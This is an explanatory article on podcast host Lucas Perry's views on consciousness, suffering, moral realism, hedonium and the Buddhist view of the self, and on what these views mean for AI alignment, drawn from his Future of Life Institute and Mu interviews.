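# Lucas Perry on consciousness, suffering and the self, and what they mean for AI

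## Who is Lucas Perry, and how do we know what Perry believes?

Lucas Perry is a podcast host who has interviewed AI researchers, philosophers and meditation teachers about artificial intelligence, ethics and consciousness. Perry recorded most of the AI interviews for the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that has worked since 2014 on large-scale risks from technology, including AI and nuclear weapons. Perry started the institute's AI Alignment Podcast in April 2018, took over its main podcast at the end of 2019 and left in 2022. That August, Perry started an independent podcast called Mu.

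AI alignment is the problem of getting AI systems to pursue the goals people want them to pursue. Perry kept steering discussions of it towards older questions about experience and the self. Readers have to piece together Perry's own answers from remarks made on air, usually while Perry was interviewing someone else.

### From nuclear weapons to podcasting

Perry studied philosophy at Boston College, according to *Lucas Perry*, a short biography from Long Now Boston. In college, Perry came across the study of existential risks, threats that could permanently and drastically harm intelligent life on Earth. Davey (2016) reported in *Effective Altruism and Existential Risks* that this discovery helped change Perry's career plans, and that Perry was by then giving talks to persuade other students to change theirs.

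Perry was at the institute by the spring of 2016 and worked at first on nuclear weapons. On 2 April that year, the mayor of Cambridge, near Boston, announced that the city would pull its $1 billion pension fund out of companies that make them. The Future of Life Institute's *FLI Spring Newsletter 2016* (2016) singles out Perry for putting the idea to the city council. In December, on the institute's year-end podcast, *FLI 2016* (2016), Perry gave their job as Project Coordinator and said they were interested in two things for 2017, more divestment and a study of what various groups were recommending on AI policy. AI soon took up more of the job. Perry helped to organise the institute's Beneficial AI conference in 2017, worked on grants for AI safety research, and began the alignment series in April 2018.

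Perry later took over the main Future of Life Institute (FLI) podcast from Ariel Conn, who had hosted it for several years. Kumar (2019) announced the handover in *FLI October, 2019 Newsletter* on 1 November 2019. On 18 February 2022, Jones (2022) wrote in *FLI February 2022 Newsletter* that Perry would be "moving on from FLI very soon" and advertised for a new host. FLI now lists Gus Docker as host.

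Perry's *Mu* (2022) has fourteen episodes, the first from 15 August 2022 and the latest from 14 December 2023. Its guests talk mostly about consciousness and the contemplative life, but in December 2022 Perry also talked for nearly two hours with Culum Brown, a biologist who studies the minds of fish.

### What the alignment series was for

Perry had argued for such a series before it existed. In December 2017 Perry and Meia Chita-Tegmark, a psychologist and co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, held a workshop in Long Beach, California, to get engineers talking with philosophers, psychologists and political scientists. Both described the workshop as guests in the institute's *AI and the Value Alignment Problem with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Lucas Perry* (2018), recorded that February. Perry complained that people had so far treated alignment as a purely technical matter. Chita-Tegmark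 remembered a roboticist asking the ethicists to just say what to implement, though they do not seem to have had a list ready. Perry came away thinking that the participants could not agree even on the minimum conditions for safely deploying artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI with the full range of human intellectual abilities.

Perry argues for involving ethicists because an intelligent system can model the world and act to narrow the range of possible futures to the ones it is aiming for, but that ability doesn't settle which futures are worth aiming for. Someone has to work that out while every developer has a reason to skimp on safety, since whoever builds AGI first stands to gain so much. Perry therefore divided alignment into a technical problem, an ethical problem, and a problem of governance and international coordination. With colleagues Jessica Cussins and Richard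 Mallah, Perry drew a large tree-shaped map of the concepts under each heading, hoping that people working on one branch would learn something about the others.

The first guest of the new series was Dylan Hadfield-Menell, then a doctoral student at Berkeley. He worked on inverse reinforcement learning, in which a machine infers what a person wants by watching what they do. In the Future of Life Institute's *Inverse Reinforcement Learning and Inferring Human Preferences with Dylan Hadfield-Menell* (2018), Perry promised to cover social, political and ethical questions as well as technical ones, and said the meaning of "value-aligned" was an open question.

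Perry's conversation with Hadfield-Menell is typical of how he worked. Hadfield-Menell described a simple model of a robot with an off switch. If the robot is unsure of its objective and believes that the person in charge is perfectly rational, it will always let that person turn it off. The guarantee fails if the model includes even a small amount of human irrationality. Perry asked what happens when there are seven or eight billion people, and how a machine could obey the right ones to the right degree, or whether that was a tangle of political and ethical questions that would take years. Hadfield-Menell thought it was closer to a tangle, and was still trying to get a good grasp of the case with one robot and one person.

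In the Future of Life Institute's *FLI December 2019 Newsletter* (2020) the staff described the series as "blending science, philosophy, ethics and more". Perry gave the fullest justification for the blend on 16 January 2020, when introducing the Future of Life Institute's *Identity and the AI Revolution with David Pearce and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2020). Why should a podcast on AI alignment spend two hours on personal identity? Perry answered by separating two senses of the word "alignment":

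- In the narrow sense, alignment is the task of programming AI systems to understand human values and act in accordance with them. Perry called this strictly a technical problem, one that draws on machine learning, neuroscience and several other fields.
- In the broad sense, which Perry preferred, alignment also takes in governance, ethics, the setting in which the technical work happens, and the motives of the people who do it.

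The motives are new, because Perry's three-part division of 2018 had no heading for the inner life of AI researchers. Chita-Tegmark had pointed out in the same conversation, though, that people often fail to act on values they sincerely hold. By 2020 Perry was arguing that researchers and policymakers each have some idea of who they are, and that this idea affects what they want, what they think is right and therefore what they build. Perry went further in the Future of Life Institute's *John Prendergast on Non-dual Awareness and Wisdom for the 21st Century*, an undated conversation with a psychologist and meditator that Perry released as a personal special, outside the institute's official podcast. Perry said there that we need to "debug ourselves in order to debug AI", because if alignment means copying the values that people generally have now, AI will probably amplify the blind spots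 that produced today's dangers.

The worry about copying present-day values is reasonable, and it doesn't depend on any view about meditation. A machine that had faithfully learned the majority opinion of 1800 would have learned to accept slavery. The claim about researchers' self-understanding has less support. Perry gives no example in either introduction of a design decision that went wrong because of how the designer thought about the self. The problem in its broad sense is also harder to work on. Hadfield-Menell could prove things about one robot and one person because the problem was small, and it's hard to know what would count as progress on the motives of humanity. However, Perry did not propose dropping the narrow problem, and said that identity mattered from both perspectives.

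### The vocabulary

Perry and the guests use a handful of philosophical terms, often without stopping to explain them.

A being is *conscious*, or has "subjective experience", if there is something it is like to be that being. For example, there is something it is like to be a person with a bad cold, but presumably nothing it is like to be a box of tissues.

*Qualia* (singular *quale*) are the felt qualities of experience. An instrument can measure the wavelengths of light that a ripe tomato reflects, but the tomato also looks red to the person looking at it, and that look is a quale. *Valence* is how good or bad an experience feels. It is positive for a warm bath on a cold day and negative for a stubbed toe. Valence and qualia can vary separately. For example, two people may taste much the same bitterness in coffee, but only one of them may enjoy it.

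*Functionalism* is the view that a mind is defined by the information processing it carries out, whatever it is made of. A game of chess is similarly defined by its pattern of moves, whether it is played with wooden pieces, on a phone or by post. If minds are like this, a computer that did the same processing as a brain would have the same experiences. Opponents think that the material or its physical organisation matters, so a computer could do everything a person does and feel nothing.

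*Moral realism* is the view that some moral claims are true regardless of what anyone prefers. A realist can say that "It is wrong to torture cats" would stay true even if everybody came to enjoy torturing them. *Anti-realists* deny that any moral claim is true in this way. In the Future of Life Institute's *The Metaethics of Joy, Suffering, and Artificial Intelligence* (16 August 2018), Perry explained one anti-realist view, emotivism, on which a person who calls suffering wrong is expressing a feeling, as a crowd does by booing, and so says nothing true or false. Error theorists, who are also anti-realists, think that moral sentences do make claims about the world, but that all of these claims are false.

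Perry thought this dispute mattered quite directly to AI. When Conn asked in February 2018 whether anyone could ever finish solving alignment, Perry replied that the technical and governance problems looked solvable in principle, but that the ethical one depended on who was right about realism. If there are moral facts, there is a correct goal to give the machines, and the work could one day be complete. If there are none, people will have to keep adjusting the goal indefinitely.

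A *moral patient* is a being whose interests count morally for its own sake. A dog is a moral patient and a car isn't, so someone who kicks a neighbour's dog wrongs the dog as well as the neighbour, while someone who kicks the neighbour's car wrongs only the neighbour. Perry was already asking in 2018 whether an AI system might be a moral patient, and the August episode includes possible experiences in machines among the ethical issues that AI raises.

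### Reading a host's remarks

What Perry says as an interviewer is evidence of Perry's opinion only when Perry presents it as an opinion. Interviewers often say things they don't believe. They raise objections, give the audience background and try out ideas to see how the guest responds.

Perry sometimes plainly marks a view as personal. In the January 2020 introduction, Perry presents the broad sense of alignment with the words "In the way that I think about the problem", and the Prendergast introduction has a similar "in my view". Introductions are good evidence of Perry's views because Perry is speaking alone, with no guest to draw out. The February 2018 conversation is also good evidence, because Perry was a guest and Conn was asking for Perry's opinions.

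At other times Perry presents the view of someone outside the conversation. The guests in August 2018 were David Pearce, a transhumanist philosopher who wants to use biotechnology to abolish suffering, and Brian Tomasik, a writer who gives reducing suffering priority over other goals. Pearce calls himself a moral realist, on the unusual ground that the badness of agony is a fact about the physical world that we learn by feeling it. Tomasik objected that a value which exists only in minds isn't what people usually mean by an objective one. Perry then described the more familiar kind of realist, who believes that moral facts hold independently of anyone's point of view and that we discover them much as a mathematician discovers truths of geometry. Neither guest had defended that position, and Perry did not adopt it. The remark begins "I think that traditionally the moral realist view is that",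 so "I think" introduces a claim about the history of philosophy rather than Perry's own view of morality.

Perry also leaves some questions open. In the Prendergast introduction, Perry argues that self-knowledge belongs in alignment, but then allows that technical and political work might turn out to be enough to deal with the great risks. Perry says of the inner work, "I wonder how necessary or helpful it truly might be". This doubt should be quoted along with the argument, but it isn't a retraction.

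Perry's restatements of what a guest has just said cause more trouble than any of these, because there are so many of them and they usually begin with "Right". In August 2018 he summed up Pearce as holding that it is "analytically true" (true by the meaning of the words) that suffering is bad. Pearce didn't entirely accept this summary. He immediately objected that a man who hears voices might say it is analytically true that they are the voices of God, and that would prove nothing. Perry was trying to state Pearce's view, so the summary is very weak evidence of what Perry himself believes.

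Perry's conditional remarks also need careful reading. In February 2018 Perry described a future in which computers run vast numbers of suffering minds at far more than biological speed. Perry said this follows "given certain sorts of assumptions" about consciousness, chiefly that it does not require biological matter, and that it was unclear how likely such an outcome was. Without those qualifications, the description would sound like the opinion of a committed functionalist. It is good evidence that Perry took digital suffering seriously, but not that Perry believed computers could suffer.

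The institute's staff edited at least some of the transcripts for style and clarity, so an argument should not depend on a single word. Perry's on-air remarks also mostly date from 2018 to 2023, and the latest recording is the December 2023 episode of *Mu*. Perry made them before the AI systems of 2026 existed and may since have changed their mind about any of them.

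## Which experiences matter to Perry, and what should AI aim at?

Perry stated a moral position most plainly in an August 2018 Future of Life Institute interview with Brian Tomasik and David Pearce, though he didn't fully agree with either. Both guests care most about suffering, but they disagree about what makes it bad. Pearce thinks the badness of agony is a fact about the world. Tomasik says he opposes suffering because he has felt it himself and feels for others in pain, and he doesn't think any further fact underlies the emotion.

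### Do preferences matter in themselves?

Much alignment research tries to make machines work out what people want and help them get it. Perry asked the guests whether getting what you want is valuable in itself, or whether wants are just a useful sign of what will make you feel better.

Tomasik thought they have some value of their own, and gave the example of a deathbed wish. Suppose a dying woman asks her son to burn her letters. If he secretly keeps them, she will never feel disappointed. Tomasik would still give her wish some weight, because he would strongly want people to respect his own, and by the golden rule he should do the same for others.

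Perry replied by imagining a machine that badly wants to flip a bit (a single 0 or 1 in a computer's memory) back and forth forever. If satisfying preferences is good in itself, we should apparently want to fill the universe with such machines and let them flip their bits. Perry concluded that preferences matter only through their "hedonic effects", meaning their effects on how good or bad experience feels. He accepted what this implies for the dying woman, saying "I'll bite the bullet on the deathbed wish thing". On his view, her son may keep the letters unless burning them would make somebody's experience better.

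Tomasik pointed out that breaking such promises has large side effects, because people who saw it happen would fear for their own wishes. He also accepted that the bit-flipper's preference counts, but only a little, because he weighs a preference by the sophistication of the mind that has it. Perry asked about a superintelligence that wanted to flip bits. Tomasik would give its preference a lot of weight, though perhaps not enough to override seven billion humans, because he thinks a mind's importance grows more slowly than its size.

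The bit-flipper is a good objection to counting every preference equally, but Tomasik doesn't do that. The example also changes two things at once, since the machine may feel nothing and what it wants is pointless. Someone who doesn't care about the bit-flipper might care more about an unfeeling machine that wanted to prove theorems. The dying woman is a harder case for Perry, because she had a full human mind and her wish was not silly.

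Perry's position is a form of hedonic consequentialism, the view that acts are right to the extent that they bring about more good experience and less bad. Two months later, in the Future of Life Institute's *On Becoming a Moral Realist with Peter Singer* (2018), Perry discussed it with the philosopher Peter Singer, who had converted to it. Singer explained why he had given up the view that we should satisfy people's preferences. Because preferences can rest on false beliefs, defenders of that view usually appeal to what people would want if they were well informed. Singer imagined a lifelong religious man who avoids sex outside marriage because he believes God forbids it. Suppose there is no God, and that without the belief he would have such sex and be happier. Singer thought it looked highly paternalistic for the man's friends to try to arrange this when he will never change his mind.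 Singer now thinks it more likely than not that happiness is the ultimate value.

Singer also argued that rational aliens would recognise some of the same moral truths we do. Perry imagined them landing and announcing that they were hedonistic consequentialists. Singer said they wouldn't necessarily be, and Perry answered, "I think they should be." Singer replied that this was a separate question. He was claiming only that they would see that similar interests deserve similar weight, whatever those interests are.

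### Happiness and suffering on one scale

Perry cares a great deal about suffering but rejects suffering-focused ethics, the family of views that give preventing suffering priority over creating happiness. A listener could easily miss this, because in the Future of Life Institute interview of January 2020 Perry named as an ideal "the vow to liberate all sentient beings in all directions from suffering". In the August 2018 interview, Perry said that we have a moral responsibility to create more happy beings, and denied that we should relieve suffering before increasing wellbeing. In the transcript, Perry sees a "symmetry between pain and suffering", evidently a slip for happiness and suffering.

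Two people can agree on how everyone in a possible future would feel and still disagree about whether to bring it about, because they weigh suffering differently. Suppose a future contains 100 units of happiness and 10 units of suffering. If the two count equally, the total is 100 − 10 = +90, and we should be glad to bring that future about. If each unit of suffering counts twenty times as much as a unit of happiness, the total is 100 − 200 = −100, and it would be better if nobody were around.

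One of Tomasik's arguments for the unequal weighting was that many people think it is bad to create someone who will suffer terribly, but not wrong, or much less wrong, to fail to create someone who would be happy. He also suggested that satisfying a desire might be like repaying a debt, which leaves nobody better off than if they had never borrowed. On that view, a perfect life is worth no more than an empty universe. Tomasik trusted these arguments less than his emotional reaction to extreme pain.

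The neuroscientist and author Sam Harris also pressed Perry on this in the Future of Life Institute's *Sam Harris on Global Priorities, Existential Risk, and What Matters Most* (2020). Harris imagined people being offered an hour of the greatest possible happiness followed by an hour of the worst possible suffering. He expected most to refuse, and shared their intuition that the bad hour would outweigh the good one. Perry was "not sure" he shared it and was suspicious of it.

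Perry could refuse Harris's offer without giving up the symmetry. Perhaps the worst pain a human brain can produce is much more intense than the greatest joy. If the joy measures 10 and the pain 50, the trade is bad even if each unit of joy and pain counts equally. Harris's example may therefore reflect a fact about human brains rather than about ethics, and future minds might have a different range.

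The supposed duty to create happy beings implies that it could be terrible for people to stop having children. Harris asked Perry to imagine that everybody independently decides not to have children, with no wish to harm anyone, and humanity dies out. Harris found it hard to call these people the worst in history, since nobody exists who has lost anything. Perry replied that, in purely consequentialist terms, this would probably be "one of the worst things that have ever happened". People might mean well and still miss an enormous amount of good. Harris agreed that it could be a horrible outcome, but didn't think it was the same as creating a hell and filling it with people.

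Pearce takes the opposite side. In the January 2020 conversation, he said that the Buddha would press an "off button", meaning a physical event that instantly destroyed all life produced by Darwinian evolution, and that he would too. He didn't recommend working on one, and would rather use biotechnology to make everybody happier. Andrés Gómez Emilsson, a consciousness researcher and the other guest, added that trying to sterilise the world and failing would be far worse than not trying.

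Perry disagreed with Pearce about the button. Perry thought the history of life so far had "probably been net negative", but was extremely optimistic about how good the future could be if people get AI alignment right. Perry was agnostic about whether the final total would be positive or negative.

The first half of this answer concedes a lot, but it has no bearing on whether to press the button, because pressing it would remove only the future and leave past suffering unchanged. Someone with Perry's ethics should therefore refuse if they expect the future to contain more happiness than suffering, and press it if they expect the reverse, however terrible the last few hundred million years were. Perry gave no estimate of how likely the good future is, so the refusal depends on a forecast about AI that Perry didn't defend in that exchange.

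### Is there a right answer for AI to find?

Perry was much less sure whether any of this is true independently of what people care about. In the August 2018 interview, Pearce argued that no one can be in agony and wonder whether agony is bad. Perry replied, "I can get behind that", and claimed to be committed to the view "when I'm feeling less nihilistic about morality". Later, Perry was very sympathetic to both guests and hovered "somewhere in between".

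Perry then told the philosopher William MacAskill, in the Future of Life Institute's *Moral Uncertainty and the Path to AI Alignment with William MacAskill* (2018), that he had felt "quite depressed and nihilistic" after the earlier episode. MacAskill cheered him up a bit, though he gave about a 50% chance to the view that nothing is good or bad. His favourite alternative was that goodness and badness are real properties of experience. He imagined a robot scientist that has recorded every physical fact about the world but has never felt anything. The robot would wrongly find it absurd that some lumps of matter have feelings. MacAskill thought we should therefore be slow to dismiss the badness of pain just because it looks odd next to physics.

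Perry worried that goodness might be an "evolutionary fiction", something we believe in because the belief helped our ancestors survive. MacAskill took the worry seriously but thought it should make little difference to what we do. If nothing matters, no choice is a mistake, so we may as well act as though something does. This argument doesn't establish which things matter. Tomasik can accept it and still care about suffering without believing in moral facts.

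A month later Perry raised a similar doubt with Singer, who bases his realism on moral principles he finds self-evident. Perry said self-evidence seems to be a feeling, and that evolution could have given us that feeling whether or not the principles are true. Singer answered that evolution was unlikely to lead us to give strangers' interests the same weight as our own, yet thinkers in many cultures have arrived at something like that idea.

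Perry objected to Pearce that a mind could be committed to causing as much suffering as possible, in itself and everywhere else, and never reconsider. Pearce struggled to conceive of such a mind. Tomasik thought it depended on how suffering is defined. If suffering is partly the desire to escape, nothing can seek it out. But he thought a brain could have one system that registers pain and another that drives it to get more. Evolution would weed out such creatures, he said, which is why we don't meet them. Pearce agreed.

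In 2020 Perry raised the same objection with Harris, who defined suffering as the complete frustration of whatever a mind is aiming at. Perry thought a mind could get everything it aimed at and still be miserable throughout, which is impossible on Harris's definition. Harris compared such a mind to a climber on Everest, who is in pain and frightened but may be having the best experience of their life. Tomasik's two-part brain suggests that Perry was right, and that Harris had ruled the case out by his choice of definition.

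The objection leaves open whether suffering is really bad. Perry told Harris that the worst possible misery might be objectively bad and still fail to motivate every possible mind. That is a problem for anyone who expects a very intelligent machine to become good by learning the facts.

Even so, Perry hoped that realism was true, because it would make aligning AI "way less messy". If it is false, someone has to decide how to combine people's incompatible wishes. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on AI risk, proposed *coherent extrapolated volition*, in which the machine works out what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and got on better, and then looks for points where they agree. Tomasik thought this a reasonable target for the sake of cooperation, but he doubted that it would give a single answer. Someone who learns about utilitarianism when young may hold it for life,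 but might have held a rival theory if they had learned about that one first. Tomasik and Perry both thought that some conflicts would remain however much people reflected. Perry gave the example of people, including some Catholics, who see suffering as valuable because of what it teaches or its relation to God. He called bargaining with them over whether anyone should suffer "something I just don't want to deal with".

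If realism is true, those people are either right or wrong, and nobody has to compromise between their views. If Pearce's version of it is true, the goal is also fairly simple, which is to reduce agony and increase bliss. Perry thought that a machine might then count as aligned even if it felt nothing, as long as somebody had given it that goal. Pearce replied that such a machine would not understand what it was doing.

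Tomasik warned against relying on any of this. A moral realist might assume that a superintelligence will discover the moral truth, and that programmers therefore only need to tell it to care about whatever it finds. But if there is no moral truth, the machine will find nothing, and nobody will have done the hard work of teaching it what people value. Tomasik also wouldn't necessarily want the machine to succeed, because he would ignore the moral truth if it required us to torture as many squirrels as possible.

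Perry's hope is understandable, but it isn't evidence that realism is true. He seems to have known this, since he told MacAskill that people are biased towards giving special status to whatever they think is objective. Realism would also solve less of the problem than he hoped, because engineers would still have to find the right theory, persuade everyone else that they had found it, and build a machine that acted on it.

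### The Symmetry Theory of Valence

An AI that is supposed to improve experience also needs some way of telling which experiences are better. Gómez Emilsson and Mike Johnson, who had co-founded the Qualia Research Institute to study consciousness mathematically, proposed one in the Future of Life Institute's *On Consciousness, Qualia, and Meaning with Mike Johnson and Andrés Gómez Emilsson* (2019). Their Symmetry Theory of Valence goes roughly as follows:

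1. Consciousness is real enough for mathematics to describe it exactly. For any experience there is a mathematical object with the same structure, so that every feature of the experience corresponds to some feature of the object.
2. Valence, or how good or bad an experience feels, is also real and in principle measurable. This is *valence realism*.
3. Some feature of the mathematical object must therefore correspond to valence.
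4. That feature is symmetry. The more symmetrical the object, the more pleasant the experience.

Nobody knows how to write down the whole object, so Johnson and Gómez Emilsson suggested looking for a sign of its symmetry in the brain. A guitar string can vibrate along its whole length, in halves, in thirds and so on, and these patterns are its harmonics. The researcher Selen Atasoy had proposed describing brain activity in a similar way, as a mixture of natural waves. In one of the slowest, the two hemispheres take turns being more active. Musicians can calculate how harsh two notes sound together by adding up the clashes between each pair of their harmonics. Johnson and Gómez Emilsson wanted to do the same calculation for the brain's waves. If they are right, a person whose brain waves clash little feels good.

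As examples, they said that people hate the screech of San Francisco's underground trains, although our ancestors never heard it, and that some meditators and drug users report overwhelming bliss that isn't about anything in particular. Gómez Emilsson also claimed that a student who took, on graduation day, a drug that blocks the brain's opioids would find the day meaningless, despite having achieved the goal.

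These examples give some support to the idea that pleasure is different from getting what you want, but much less to symmetry. Our ancestors may have evolved to dislike screams, and the dislike could easily extend to trains. The graduation case fits just as well with the theory that pleasure is opioid activity, although Johnson thought all such chemical theories have counterexamples. Neither guest reported an experiment comparing the harmony in people's brains with how they said they felt. To their credit, they did say what would count against their theory, which predicts that people will report feeling better as measured harmony rises and worse as it falls. Johnson didn't fully trust such reports but thought them the best check available.

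Perry raised the main objection on behalf of functionalists. They would say that pleasure is just part of the information processing by which a brain learns what to repeat, and that adding an extra property of experience needlessly complicates our picture of the world. Perry was explicitly trying to "channel the functionalist", so this isn't evidence of Perry's own view.

Johnson replied that functionalists can't say which processing is going on. If he shakes a bag of popcorn, the kernels move in a complicated pattern, and he saw no objective way to tell whether he has just run a program that tortures somebody. He thought a theory based on physics should give a definite answer. If there is no fact about which program a physical object is running, functionalism has a serious problem, but that wouldn't show that symmetry feels good. Johnson also accepted that someone could believe valence is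 measurable without thinking that we ought to maximise it.

Perry liked the idea of measurement and said, "I would love to be able to quantify bliss and instantiate it everywhere." A year later, he asked Harris whether mathematics could define bliss, and Harris said he had no intuitions about it.

### Would it all turn into hedonium?

If bliss is all that matters and we can measure it, an obvious plan is to make as much of it as possible. *Hedonium*, or utilitronium, is hypothetical matter arranged to produce the most pleasure it can. Pearce pointed out in August 2018 that a superintelligence that weighed pleasure and pain equally and aimed for the greatest total would apparently have to convert everything within its reach into hedonium. That would eliminate friendships, music and football, unless they were the most efficient way of producing pleasure.

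Perry saw the problem, and asked Johnson and Gómez Emilsson whether, if their view of valence was true, "it's all just going to turn into hedonium in the end". Johnson opposed big unilateral moves and thought there would be plenty of time to get things right. Gómez Emilsson wanted to keep options open while people learned more, though he admitted this would take "a cosmic level of coordination". These are reasons to wait, but they don't explain what would be wrong with hedonium.

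Many alignment researchers would say that it leaves out nearly everything we care about. Johnson summarised their view, which he attributed to Yudkowsky, as the *complexity of value*. If every possible future is a point in a space with a thousand dimensions, one for each thing that might matter, the futures we would value fill a tiny region. A machine that gets even one dimension wrong can miss that region completely, for example by giving us everything we want except freedom.

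Johnson suggested that value might have a unity instead. Eating ice cream, living in a just society and talking with someone you love may all be valuable because they feel good. He said that a chocolate bar activates the same brain regions as a transcendental religious experience. If value does have this unity, engineers would have one thing to get right instead of a thousand, and the alignment problem might be much easier than people fear.

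The brain evidence can't settle this, because the brain might use one signal to keep track of many different things that people value for their own sake. A shop likewise prices bread and books in the same currency, but its customers don't want them for their prices. Many people would rather know that their partner was unfaithful than be happily deceived, and they aren't obviously mistaken about their own values.

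Perry's stated ethics nevertheless fits unity much better than complexity. Someone who thinks that preferences matter only through experience, that happiness counts as much as suffering, and that we ought to create more happy beings has no obvious reason to stop short of hedonium. Perry never told Johnson whether that outcome would be good or bad. In 2018 Pearce had mentioned a compromise in which humanity could keep its complicated life in one small bubble of civilisation and turn the rest of the accessible universe into bliss. Counting only happiness and suffering, this would be very nearly as good as converting everything.

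## What does Perry think a self is, and what is Buddhist about it?

Perry doesn't think experiences belong to anybody. Perry therefore has less reason than most people to mind a universe full of hedonium, which would contain a great deal of bliss but nobody we would recognise as a person.

The subject came up in at least five interviews between May 2019 and February 2021. Perry opened two of them, both from January 2020, by quoting the historian Yuval Noah Harari. Harari had talked with Max Tegmark, a physicist and president of the Future of Life Institute, in the institute's *On Consciousness, Morality, Effective Altruism & Myth* (2019). Harari advised people to get to know themselves better, as protection against the naive utopias that powerful technology makes tempting.

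### Three views of identity

The Future of Life Institute introduces the conversation with Pearce and Gómez Emilsson using a thought experiment from *Reasons and Persons* (1984), by the philosopher Derek Parfit. You step into a machine that records the arrangement of all your atoms, destroys you, and sends the record to Mars at the speed of light. A machine there builds an exact copy of you from local materials. The copy remembers your childhood and thinks it has made a quick trip from Earth. The question is whether you have travelled to Mars or died.

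The answer depends on what makes somebody the same person over time, and Gómez Emilsson described three views of this. He had credited the classification to Daniel Kolak, a philosopher and mathematician, in the Future of Life Institute interview of May 2019.

- *Closed individualism* is the common-sense view. You start existing when you are born and stop when you die (or carry on as a soul), and you are a different person from everybody else throughout. On this view it matters enormously whether the person on Mars is you, and you should find out before stepping in.
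- *Empty individualism* says that you exist only for a single moment of experience. The person on Mars isn't you, but neither is the person who will get out of your bed tomorrow, so the machine is no worse than a night's sleep.
- *Open individualism* says that there is only one subject, who has everybody's experiences. You will be on Mars whether or not you use the machine, if anyone is there.

Most people feel that they are the same person they were a second ago. Gómez Emilsson argued that this feeling is poor evidence for the closed view, because it fits all three views. If a new subject came into existence every moment, each one would have the memories of the last and feel just as continuous. He was also cautious about people who become convinced on psychedelic drugs that we are all one, because a changed sense of self doesn't show that they merged with the cosmos.

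### What Perry believes instead

Perry has consistently rejected the closed view, and told Johnson and Gómez Emilsson that seeing through it had made a tremendous difference to Perry's life. Which view replaced it is less clear. In January 2020 Perry mentioned "my empty individualism" in passing, as a possible reason for liking a future in which AIs succeed us. But eight months earlier Perry had wanted to "reject all identity as arbitrary", which rules out the open and empty views too.

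Perry's 2019 argument was mainly against the open view. Perry thought that saying we are all one consciousness is like saying "we're all one electromagnetism". Electromagnetism is at work in every brain, but nobody concludes that all brains belong to the same person. Perry suggested that consciousness is also a general feature of the world, with no identity of its own.

In the Future of Life Institute interview of January 2020, Gómez Emilsson said that a frightened person sees a snake as something alien, although the snake they see is part of their own experience. Perry wondered whether it was also a mistake to call the experience your own, and suggested that perhaps "there's just snake experience and it's neither yours nor not yours".

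This differs slightly from empty individualism, which holds that the snake experience has an owner who lasts as long as it does. Perry was suggesting that it has no owner. The 2019 statement is probably the better guide, since Perry made it at length and deliberately. But Perry doesn't seem to have settled the matter, and at the end of the 2020 conversation reported feeling more confused than at the start, "which is very good".

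Perry nevertheless wanted to keep the self as a convention. A national border is also a convention, but police can still arrest people for crossing it. Perry said something similar about human rights in the Future of Life Institute's *Identity, Information & the Nature of Reality with Anthony Aguirre* (2020). Nothing in physics gives people rights, but it is very useful for everyone to agree that they do have them.

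Aguirre, a cosmologist and co-founder of the institute, thought such conventions have worked partly because each body has come with one brain, one mind and one self. If people could copy their minds or connect their brains, it would be unclear who had the rights. Perry hoped a future science of consciousness would let us value beings according to what they experience. Aguirre doubted this would be enough, and neither of them knew of a philosopher who had worked out a replacement for the conventions.

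### How Buddhist is this?

Buddhists traditionally teach *non-self*, the doctrine that a person has no permanent core. An old Buddhist text compares a person to a chariot, which has wheels, an axle and a pole, but is not a further thing in addition to its parts. Later Buddhist philosophers distinguished *conventional* truth from *ultimate* truth. It is conventionally true that the chariot exists and that you can ride in it, but a list of what ultimately exists would not include it.

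The Future of Life Institute's *Stephen Batchelor on Awakening, Embracing Existential Risk, and Secular Buddhism* (2020) includes definitions that Perry recorded afterwards, with the warning "I'm not an expert". Perry explained non-self much as above. *Emptiness* extends the idea to everything else, so tables and galaxies are also temporary appearances that depend on causes and vanish when the causes do. *Non-duality* is the claim that reality isn't really divided into separate things, including a self and a world.

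In May 2019 Perry used the words "ultimate" and "conventional", which resemble Buddhist terms, without mentioning Buddhism. Perry made the connection explicit in January 2020, equating the Buddhist view of the self with empty individualism in the conversation with Pearce and Gómez Emilsson. Two weeks later, Perry told Aguirre that people should look at what their idea of themselves is made of and stop mistaking the conventional for the ultimate, and added, "That's the Buddhist perspective".

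Gómez Emilsson, by contrast, thought Buddhists regard almost any view of identity, including the view that we are all one, as a source of suffering because people become attached to it. If he is right, Perry's rejection of all identity in 2019 was closer to Buddhism than the empty individualism of 2020.

Perry's ideal of freeing all sentient beings from suffering closely resembles the *bodhisattva vow*, a Buddhist's promise to seek awakening for everyone's sake. Perry called this ideal only "the vow" in January 2020, but in the Batchelor episode Perry defined the related term *bodhicitta* as a mind that strives for awakening so that all beings can be free of suffering.

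Batchelor was a Buddhist monk when he was young and had practised for 45 years. He thought Perry was making too much of special insights into how things really are. Batchelor said that the Buddha never spoke of "ultimate truth" and that awakening mostly means responding well to whatever is happening. Perry accepted much of this but defended insight, saying that people can feel immense relief when they stop believing they are a "poor little self" who is going to die.

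They also disagreed about whether the relief could be complete. Perry said that pain is inevitable but "suffering is optional". Batchelor called this a cliché and said that the early Buddhist texts use a single word, *dukkha*, for both pain and suffering. He expected compassion to make people suffer more, since they would feel other people's pain as well as their own.

Perry's sympathies were moving beyond Buddhism by the time of the conversation with John Prendergast, which the Future of Life Institute posted on 9 February 2021. Perry described having been a "pretty hardcore scientific materialist" but becoming less confident in that view because it didn't take consciousness seriously. Perry also quoted the Indian sage Nisargadatta Maharaj, who looked inside himself and saw he was nothing, then looked out and saw he was everything.

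"I am everything" sounds a lot like open individualism, which Perry had compared to electromagnetism two years earlier. But Perry valued the quotation as a description of experience, and admitted to not having made sense of the metaphysics but didn't think that mattered.

### From no self to caring about everyone

The metaphysics matters more if Perry wants to draw moral conclusions from it. Perry set out the argument in the Future of Life Institute interview of January 2020, roughly as follows:

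1. I can feel my own pain and not yours. This is a limit on what I can know.
2. Closed individualists go further, and think that some experiences are *mine* and the rest are not.
3. People are selfish, so they give priority to whatever they regard as theirs.
4. Someone who stopped identifying with one stream of experience could therefore "care about all instances of wellbeing and suffering much more equally".

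Perry drew two conclusions from this way of thinking in May 2019. The first was that "Bliss is bliss", and that there is no such thing as your bliss or mine. If a machine can produce an hour of joy, it doesn't matter who experiences it. The second was that people who hope to live forever through AI are misguided. Perry didn't think the information that makes up anyone alive today was particularly special, and compared preserving it at the expense of better minds to bringing "Windows 7 into the world of Windows 10".

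In January 2020 Perry added an argument for veganism. He said that most people feel lucky to have been born as themselves, while somebody, or something, is having the experiences of billions of cows, pigs and chickens. "I could just die and wake up as a cow 10 billion times," he said, and he found the thought motivating even if it was irrational.

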